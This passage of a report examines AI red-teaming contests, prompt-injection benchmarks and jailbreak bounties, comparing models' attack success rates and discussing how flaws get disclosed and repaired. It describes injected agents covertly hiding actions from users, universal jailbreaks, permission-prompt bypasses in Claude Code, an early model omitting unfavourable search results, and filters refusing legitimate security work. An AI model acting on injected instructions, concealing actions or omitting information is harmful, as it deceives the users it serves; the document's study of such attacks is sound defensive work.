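Gray Swan and the institute also used the contest to recruit, offering the ten best entrants fast-tracked job interviews.

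### The first benchmark

Gray Swan then turned the entries into the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a test it could run on any model. It filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario, which gave 4,700 attacks. When it ran them on 19 models, most failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which nobody had attacked in the contest. The entrants had therefore found weaknesses that many models shared, so a developer could learn from the results even if its model had not been in the contest.

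Gray Swan kept the benchmark private, partly to stop criminals from using the attacks and partly to prevent overfitting. If a developer trained a model to refuse those particular attacks, the model would score well but might still fall for a slightly different one. Secrecy gave only partial protection against overfitting, because the sponsoring companies already had all the attacks from the contest, presumably including the ones in the benchmark.

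### Who received the attacks from the next contest

In the 2025 challenge, indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that the agent reads, worked almost five times as often as attacks typed directly to the model. Gray Swan devoted its next large contest to indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

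The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write software or operate a computer through its screen. In 32 of them, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. For example, an agent asked to find urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would see an ordinary reply and miss the deadline.

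Entrants had an easier task than most criminals would, because they could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to an attacker who gets one turn. But successes kept rising in step with attempts until the end, so a longer contest would probably have found many more attacks that worked.

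This time, each partner company received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download, not those on its competitors' models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything. Dziemian and colleagues publicly released the software for running the scenarios and 95 attacks on an open model called Qwen, none of which worked on any closed model. They also offered to test other models on the full benchmark.

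A company has good reason to keep competitors from getting a list of ways to break its current product, but the restriction probably makes the contest less useful to the developers that most need help. When the researchers tried attacks on models other than the original target, attacks that had worked on a robust model were particularly likely to work on a weaker one, while the reverse was much less common. The developer of a weak model could therefore learn a lot from attacks on its competitors' stronger models, but it doesn't receive them.

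Researchers who did not take part can reuse even less. They can run the scenarios with their own attacks, but only about 1% of the successful attacks are public.

### What the American government gains

CAISI is part of NIST, the agency that ran the contest for the AES cipher, and had helped judge the 2025 challenge under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains why the centre takes part. A fixed set of attacks soon becomes a poor guide to security, because real attackers keep inventing new ones and adapting them to particular defences. A contest gives evaluators new attacks from people trying hard to succeed, including against models that already withstand the known ones.

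CAISI helped design the analysis of the 2026 contest and receives the data in return. It plans to use the data to advise on the design of future contests and to improve how it measures AI security. It also believes that comparing models can help customers judge the risks of those they might adopt, since the contest showed large differences that the models' capabilities alone did not explain.

If CAISI carries out these plans, the contest will have changed how a government tests AI, including models whose developers had nothing to do with Gray Swan. CAISI had already published work on testing agents for this weakness and had found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. So the contest probably gave it better material for work it was already doing.

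### From the contests to Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, reports how Claude and its competitors performed on the first benchmark, in tests run by Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers given one attempt at Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, compared with 33.6% for those given ten attempts and 63% for those given a hundred. The rate was as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

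By June 2026 the benchmark had become too easy. Claude models had scored close to the maximum for several releases, so Anthropic announced in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it would replace the benchmark. The new one contains 1,130 attacks from another Gray Swan contest, held in early 2026 with 28 new scenarios. The attacks were chosen because they worked on many different models.

Opus 5 was the next model that Anthropic tested on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released on 24 July, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

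| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the rate for 15 attempts would be about 38% (1 − 0.969<sup>15</sup>). The measured rate is probably lower because the model is weak in some scenarios and resists attacks in others, however often the attacker tries. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate for 15 attempts from the rate for one, and a company that publishes only the single-attempt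 rate will make its model look much safer.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier shared the results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). He maintained that nobody can prevent prompt injection attacks in general but agreed that developers are getting much better at blocking them in specific cases.

Gray Swan added about 670 attacks from more recent contests to the benchmark for the card that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, while Fable 5.1's was 1.0%. The new attacks are probably why Opus 5 did worse. Anthropic had also changed the test so that a safety filter could pass some requests to an older model, but it found that this did not make the Fable models easier to attack on this benchmark.

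The September card also explains a bias that can make companies appear to improve when they haven't. Suppose two models are equally secure. Contest entrants make 1,000 attempts on the first, 20 succeed, and five of those 20 also work on the second. A benchmark made of those 20 attacks would show a 100% success rate against the first model and 25% against the second. If the second model were the successor to the first, its developer could report a large improvement that had not happened. Anthropic now leaves out models that entrants attacked in the contests that supplied the benchmark. Its July comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 avoids this problem because neither model was in the contest. The same is true of the comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

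### OpenAI's models barely changed

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.8 percentage points better than its predecessor, although OpenAI had as much opportunity as Anthropic to learn from the contests. OpenAI co-sponsored the 2025 challenge, which entitled it to the full set of attacks, and some of its employees co-wrote the 2026 paper. If having the attacks were enough to make a company's next model more secure, OpenAI's score should also have improved clearly.

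VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's own test of known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. An earlier model had done better, scoring 0.998. This test and Gray Swan's measure different things, but neither shows OpenAI's models becoming steadily harder to attack.

The comparison may understate OpenAI's progress because it covers a single step from one model to the next, and OpenAI may have made larger gains earlier or since. The figures also come from Anthropic, a competitor that helped build the benchmark and came first on it. But the set-up does not seem to have favoured Claude, because in July Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the publicly available versions of its competitors' models with whatever safeguards those included.

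Google may have improved more. In a one-week contest that Anthropic described in June, attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on GPT-5.5. By September, a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had the lowest attack success rate of any non-Anthropic model on the refreshed benchmark, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the other non-Anthropic models had rates between 24% and 53%. The two tests differ too much to measure the change, but Gemini's higher ranking suggests that it improved relative to other companies' models.

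### What other companies publish

The results for OpenAI, Google and Meta on the newer benchmark come from Anthropic's cards. VentureBeat compared what the four companies had published by about the start of June 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported a Gray Swan benchmark or a live contest on prompt injection. OpenAI gave the one score for connectors. Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant but gave no number. Meta tested its separate protective software, rather than a Meta model, on a public academic benchmark, where the software cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%.

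VentureBeat also stated that Meta published no card for a closed model, although Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the company's tests for catastrophic risks and the model's wider behaviour. All of these companies have released newer models since June, so their reporting may have changed.

An earlier VentureBeat table from 2026 lists Gray Swan among the outside testers of Claude Opus 4.6 but not of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may well use Gray Swan's results internally, since Kahn names both among the companies Gray Swan helps test models before release. But customers cannot check a private test or use it to compare products. So far, the contests have clearly changed what one company reports, but the evidence that they changed reporting across the industry is weak.

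Anthropic's choice to report these results is partly commercial, since a company has more reason to publish a comparison if it expects to come first. But Anthropic has published unflattering results too. In September it reported results from a stronger version of Shade, a Gray Swan tool that uses AI to attack models automatically. The older version had broken Claude Sonnet 5 in 7 of 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and the stronger one broke it in 36.

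### Why Claude became harder to attack

Claude models had four of the five lowest attack success rates in the 2025 challenge, including the three lowest. Anthropic had not yet received any attacks from that contest, so the contest's data cannot explain why Claude models were more secure than their competitors at that point. The contests can explain at most some of the improvement since then.

General progress in AI is also a poor explanation. In both contests, a model's capability was only weakly linked to how well it resisted attack, and the 2025 paper reports little sign that newer models were more secure. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in its series, was about as easy to attack as GPT-5.5. Making models more resistant therefore requires deliberate work by developers.

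Anthropic was taking measures against prompt injection by the time it released Opus 4.5. In simulated tests of an early version, the model twice left out information relevant to AI safety, in one case unfavourable search results about Anthropic's own safety work. Anthropic concluded that this was most likely a side effect of those measures, which were evidently strong enough to worsen the model's behaviour elsewhere. But the episode came half a year after Anthropic received the attacks from the 2025 challenge, so it does not show whether the company would have taken the same measures without those attacks.

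Commercial pressure would have given Anthropic a reason to work on prompt injection, since it sells agents that act for their users. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, said he found Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection more exciting than its other test scores. OpenAI also sells agents and faces the same pressure. In December 2025 it said publicly that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Both companies had this commercial pressure and access to the attacks, so these can't explain why one improved so much more than the other. The difference must lie mostly in how each company responded, for example how many people it assigned to the problem or how it trained its models.

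Anthropic could also have trained its models on the contest attacks. It received many of them, and it does not state in its description of the newer benchmark whether it kept them out of training. If it used them, the scores would overstate how well Claude resists unfamiliar attacks. In the one-week contest reported in June, entrants devised new attacks for 11 new scenarios without knowing which model they were facing. Only 0.19% of attacks succeeded against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 1.41% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.08% for GPT-5.5. Training on old attacks may have contributed to this improvement, but because the contest used new ones, the models had clearly learned to do more than recognise a fixed list.

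Claude also improved on tests that did not come from the contests, and by more. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of a single attack fell by 60% on the newer benchmark, from 0.5% to 0.2%, and by 92% against the original Shade tool in coding tasks, from 7.03% to 0.56%. If Anthropic had mainly taught Claude to resist the contest's attacks, the benchmark should have shown the larger gain. The results suggest a broader defence, although Shade is also a Gray Swan product and may incorporate lessons from the contests.

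Security in one setting still did not guarantee it in another. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the contest benchmark, at 2.6% against 5.9%. But in Anthropic's own tests of web-browsing agents without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time on Mythos 5 and only 0.93% on Sonnet 5. A company that relied on the contest benchmark alone could have picked the more vulnerable model for browsing. With the safeguards Anthropic adds to its browser products, no attack on either model succeeded.

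On this evidence, the contests contributed most clearly to how Anthropic measures its models' safety. They gave it attacks from outside the company, a comparison with competitors and a harder test once an earlier one had become too easy for its models. They may also have helped it build better defences, but outsiders cannot separate that help from the work Anthropic was doing anyway. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is more consistent with results spreading only where someone is ready to adopt them than with a contest changing a whole industry.

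### Why companies keep sponsoring, and who can still compete

Other companies have paid for similar contests. Microsoft ran one from December 2024 to February 2025 in which researchers attacked specific defences against indirect prompt injection. Its security response centre said the contest aimed to improve those defences and make the attacks more widely known (MSRC, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025). Attacking a specific defence rather than a whole model has the advantage that the results show directly which protection failed.

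In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with the $300,000 competition, its largest so far. The sponsors included Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the younger AI developer Reflection AI, but not OpenAI, which had sponsored the 2025 challenge. The prize money was more than seven times that of the previous published contest, which suggests that the sponsors found the earlier results useful. AI companies can also get attacks through Gray Swan's private contests, in which vetted people sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards. If the public contests stopped, the largest companies could buy much of the same information, while independent researchers and smaller developers would lose more.

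Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In 2024 most targets were chatbots, and the best performer on the platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking them. Setting up an attack on an agent takes much more technical skill. The platform's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep them interested.

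The number of entrants fell from almost 2,000 in the 2025 challenge to 464 in the contest published in 2026. Prize money came to roughly $86 per entrant in both, so the smaller total purse could explain the drop without any shortage of skill. The sponsors paid about $4.60 in prizes for each successful attack in the later contest, up from $2.80, but the later rules were also stricter because entrants usually had to hide what the agent had done.

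A shrinking pool would make the contests less effective at bringing people into AI safety. The results would also depend on fewer people, and Dziemian and colleagues already found that a small number of skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence. If those few left or all favoured similar attacks, a model could appear secure because nobody had tried the approach that would break it. Gray Swan's beginner challenges may bring in replacements. Automated attackers such as Shade could fill some of the gap, and since companies can run them at any time, companies would have less need to sponsor public contests.

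## Bounties for flaws in AI systems

Red-teaming competitions usually last a few weeks, and people keep finding flaws after the competitions close. A bounty has no closing date or ranking, but testers still compete, because programmes normally pay only the first person to report each flaw.

A bounty also gives the company more control over what other people learn. Under the May 2026 terms of its public security bounty, Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a flaw exists. It asks researchers not to disclose a flaw, or even that they have found one, until it has confirmed in writing. Other people therefore benefit mainly if the company repairs the flaw or publishes what it learned.

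### Who reports flaws, and what higher rewards buy

Most of the evidence on bounties comes from ordinary software. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) studied more than 480,000 reports sent between 2012 and mid-2021 to Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. Only 17.5% of the 31,754 people who sent a report received money, and the top 100 earned 44% of the total. Some programmes offered recognition instead of cash, but even in those that paid, only 18.5% of reports earned money.

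Unlike many losing contest entries, an invalid or duplicate bounty report mostly wastes the company's time. Many companies therefore invite selected researchers instead of opening a programme to everyone. Zrahia and colleagues found that a higher share of reports to these private programmes described new, valid flaws than in public ones, although activity declined as the programmes aged. When 86 of them opened to the public, activity jumped and then declined, but it stayed higher than in programmes that remained private.

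In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated how rewards affect the number of valid reports, using data from programmes on HackerOne, another bounty platform, between 2014 and 2020. A 10% rise in rewards would typically bring only 1% to 2% more valid reports (an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2). They concluded that money is not the main motive for most security researchers. But they had no measure of how serious the flaws were, so they could not tell whether higher rewards brought in better reports.

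Google's experience suggests that bounties change AI safety practice beyond the winners. In July 2024 the company raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least important targets unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared reports from the 18 months before the change with those from the six months after it, covering 957 flaws in all. They also tracked two Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same.

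| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| Report of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

The total number of flaws rose by about 37%, but Wang and colleagues could not show that the higher rewards had caused this. The evidence was stronger for Google's most important systems, where the number of flaws rose by three a month, with no similar rise in the two comparison programmes.

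Google's monthly spending on severe flaws rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, an increase of roughly $17,000 for each extra flaw reported. If reports would otherwise have continued at the earlier rate, more than half of the extra money paid for reports that Google would have received anyway. The increase may still have been worthwhile, since one severe flaw can cost a company far more than $17,000.

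The higher rewards did not attract noticeably more newcomers each month, but a small group of newcomers were unusually productive, and experienced researchers found more flaws in the most valuable targets. Mid-level targets received a smaller share of the reports, which may mean that work on the most valuable targets crowded out work on them. Wang and colleagues also suspect that some of the productive newcomers had previously worked on other companies' bounties. If so, Google improved its security partly by drawing testers away from other companies, whose security suffered, and an AI company that triples its rewards might do the same to its competitors.

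### Whether the software becomes safer

Fixing a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) estimated how likely this is by counting how often a second person independently reported the same flaw in Firefox or in Chromium, the code on which Google Chrome is based. In versions in public use, second reporters found about 9% of the flaws, even though developers fixed flaws in 74 to 81 days on average. Attackers could presumably find some of them too, so leaving known flaws unfixed would be risky.

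Outsiders also reported different kinds of flaws than the companies' own staff did, which suggests that bounties found problems the staff would have missed. But attackers exploited different flaws from those either group usually reported. A company may therefore need to pay more for the kinds of flaws attackers use, instead of paying for whatever is easiest to find.

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical paper, describes another possible benefit, which is that a bounty persuades some would-be attackers to report flaws to the company instead. *Does the Outsider Help?* found that companies suffer more data breaches after they adopt a bounty, perhaps because the offer also attracts malicious hackers. Another possible explanation is that companies adopt bounties when they expect more attacks, which would make bounties look harmful even if they aren't. Breaches fell at highly risk-averse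 companies, which may be quicker to fix the flaws outsiders find. If so, the benefit of a bounty depends on how the company responds.

### Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all launched bounties for AI systems, according to Wang and colleagues. Anthropic has run several for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. It pays most for universal jailbreaks, which work across many topics and so could help someone through every stage of a dangerous project.

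In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards the company had not yet released. The safeguards were filters that block information on topics such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

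A later public challenge attracted 339 people, who had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams won a total of $55,000, and that one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. The public may have succeeded because more people took part, but they also attacked a different version of the filters.

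In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for another unreleased version. When that programme ended in May, its participants moved to a new one that covered Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on public forums, if the jailbreaks related to biological weapons. These reports could help it respond to attacks by people who never joined a bounty.

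Anthropic said the 2025 programme would contribute to its work on improving the filters, but this statement of purpose does not link a particular improvement to a particular report.

In May 2026 Anthropic told researchers in its public security bounty that it was working on a broader fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's request for permission to run a command. It warned that it would probably close further reports as duplicates. Repeated reports may have persuaded the company to fix the underlying weakness instead of each case separately, although its own engineers could also have identified the problem.

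Anthropic's security bounty does not pay for jailbreaks. The company asks people who find them to send an email, but in 2026 it opened a separate HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that make Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. So whether testers can expect a reward depends on the model and the kind of harm the company is currently studying.

### Whether a fix reaches other companies

When a programmer repairs shared software, everyone who installs the update benefits, but a company that retrains its model or adjusts its filters protects only its own customers. Gray Swan's contests showed that an attack that works on one model often works on others, so a competitor may have the same weakness without knowing it.

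Anthropic lets researchers in its security bounty report similar flaws to other companies and promises never to restrict this. But researchers have to test each company's product, accept its rules and write another report. Once they have received their reward, most have little reason to do this unless the next company also pays.

Anthropic has loosened its rules on sharing ordinary software flaws. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, it gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find and repair flaws in important software. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that in May the company began allowing participants to share information with others who might have similar weaknesses. This can help companies outside the project, but participants do not have to share anything.

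Anthropic has proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Glasswing partners. An assessor scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. The scores give a level from 0 to 4, which the company can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that helped find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in 2021, before anyone knew about the flaw, but would score zero now because any ordinary scanner can detect it.

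A common scale would help a company tell a government or a competitor how urgent a problem is. But the scale does not require anyone to pass on the report, and Anthropic describes it as an early draft. Companies could also give their bounty reports to government institutes in Britain and the United States, as Gray Swan's 2026 contest did with every successful attack. The institutes could then check which other models have the same weakness.

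### Legal protection for people who test in good faith

Some researchers don't report the flaws they find because they fear a lawsuit. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 leading HackerOne researchers in which nearly a quarter had withheld a flaw because the company had no policy explaining how to report one safely. Officials have encouraged companies to adopt such policies since at least 2017, and in 2019 the US government told its own agencies to do so.

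Anthropic promises not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules of its security bounty. They must avoid harming its systems, look at no more data than necessary and make no threats. But the company alone decides whether a tester acted in good faith, even though the tester's report may embarrass it. Its promise cannot bind prosecutors or other companies. Testers would have firmer protection if an independent body judged disputes or if the law protected research that met published conditions.

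It is also unclear how far the promise not to sue covers people who test models for jailbreaks, since the security bounty excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic says it welcomes such reports by email, but this gives testers less protection than a written promise would. A common policy could state that the same protection applies to software flaws and unsafe model behaviour.

Safeguards can hinder honest testers as well. Anthropic said Fable 5's filters would block many requests for help with bounty hunting until it had a better way to identify trustworthy users. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that in October the company expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals access with fewer safeguards. This helps established testers more than beginners, who have no record for the company to check.

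### More reports can mean fewer repairs

Wang and colleagues write that in 2025 the spread of AI tools led to a flood of poor reports, which sometimes put critical pressure on the people reviewing them. Anthropic responded in its own bounty by requiring a working demonstration of every flaw. It may close a report that is purely theoretical or a false alarm without payment, and it specifically mentions AI-written reports in its rules.

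A team that receives more reports may repair fewer flaws, even when some of the extra reports describe real ones. Suppose a team has 300 hours a month and needs two hours to check a report and 20 to repair a real flaw. If it receives 30 reports, ten of them real, it can check and repair everything in 260 hours. If AI tools raise the number to 100 reports, 20 of them real, checking takes 200 hours. The remaining 100 hours are enough for only five repairs, down from ten.

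Volunteers who maintain open-source software are especially exposed to this problem because they often have no paid staff to sort the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer program, received 45 reports from Anthropic through Glasswing, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones. The other nine were still awaiting a decision, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

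### The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed

Through Glasswing, Anthropic uses its own models to search open-source software for flaws, reports them to maintainers and tracks them in a public ledger. Glasswing is not a bounty, but it shows what happens when finding flaws becomes much easier. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November 2026. Poireault reports that it listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed.

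Some of the other 4,866 may not need repair. Anthropic (2026) says it sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without the usual outside check and that these may contain false positives, although Poireault describes the 4,866 as validated. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Stenberg's experience suggests that maintainers may reject a much larger share than the firms did. The firms also count a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

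Anthropic's summary of its results, beside the ledger, gives a higher number of repairs. The May figures in this table come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Not yet patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

VulnCheck's harshest criticism is that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but recorded only 15 more fixes. That is true of the ledger, but the summary shows 208 more patches by November, up from the 421 in September that Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that neither record includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair quietly in their own products.

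Even by Anthropic's figures, the number of unpatched reports tripled in just over five months. If they all needed repairs and no more arrived, maintainers would need almost four years to fix them at the same average pace. But many of the reports were recent. More than 60% of the ledger's entries appeared after early September, and even the well-funded developers of Chrome and Firefox took over ten weeks on average to fix a flaw.

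Anthropic seems to agree that repair is the harder part. In May, Anthropic (2026) said that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check flaws, report them and produce patches. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough. It launched a free scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their code. This avoids delays at Anthropic but moves much of the work of checking the findings to the maintainers.

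Waiting is risky because other people can now use AI to find the same flaws. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that from 2027 Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to deal with serious flaws, down from 90. The shorter deadline may make companies with spare engineers act sooner, but a volunteer who already has too many reports may miss it, and publishing details of the unfixed flaw could then help attackers.

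### When to pay for discovery and when to pay for repair

A bounty is most likely to change a company's practice if the company has engineers ready to act and the reward brings in reports of flaws that its own staff would miss. Google's increase appears to have met both conditions. For an overloaded open-source project, a larger reward would probably bring more reports than the maintainers could handle. In the earlier example, the team could repair the remaining 15 flaws with another 300 hours of engineering time, but more reports would leave it less time for repairs.

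A sponsor could pay for patches that a project's maintainer accepts, or fund someone to check reports before they reach the project. AI can write many of the patches, but the AI Cyber Challenge showed that some would be wrong, so the sponsor would still need to pay for careful review.

An AI model's safeguards are also hard to repair because a stricter filter blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin and accepted that the filters would refuse some legitimate security work. A company can therefore stop a reported jailbreak quickly with a filter that also refuses more of its users' legitimate requests. To reward a better repair, a sponsor could test whether the new safeguard stops related attacks that its designers have not seen and still allows ordinary requests.

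Sridhar and Ng describe security researcher Katie Moussouris's argument that a single flaw is often a symptom of a larger problem in how a company works. On this view, bounties are most useful to companies that can trace a report to its cause. Anthropic's broader fix for Claude Code's permission step fits her argument, since it could prevent flaws that nobody has reported yet.
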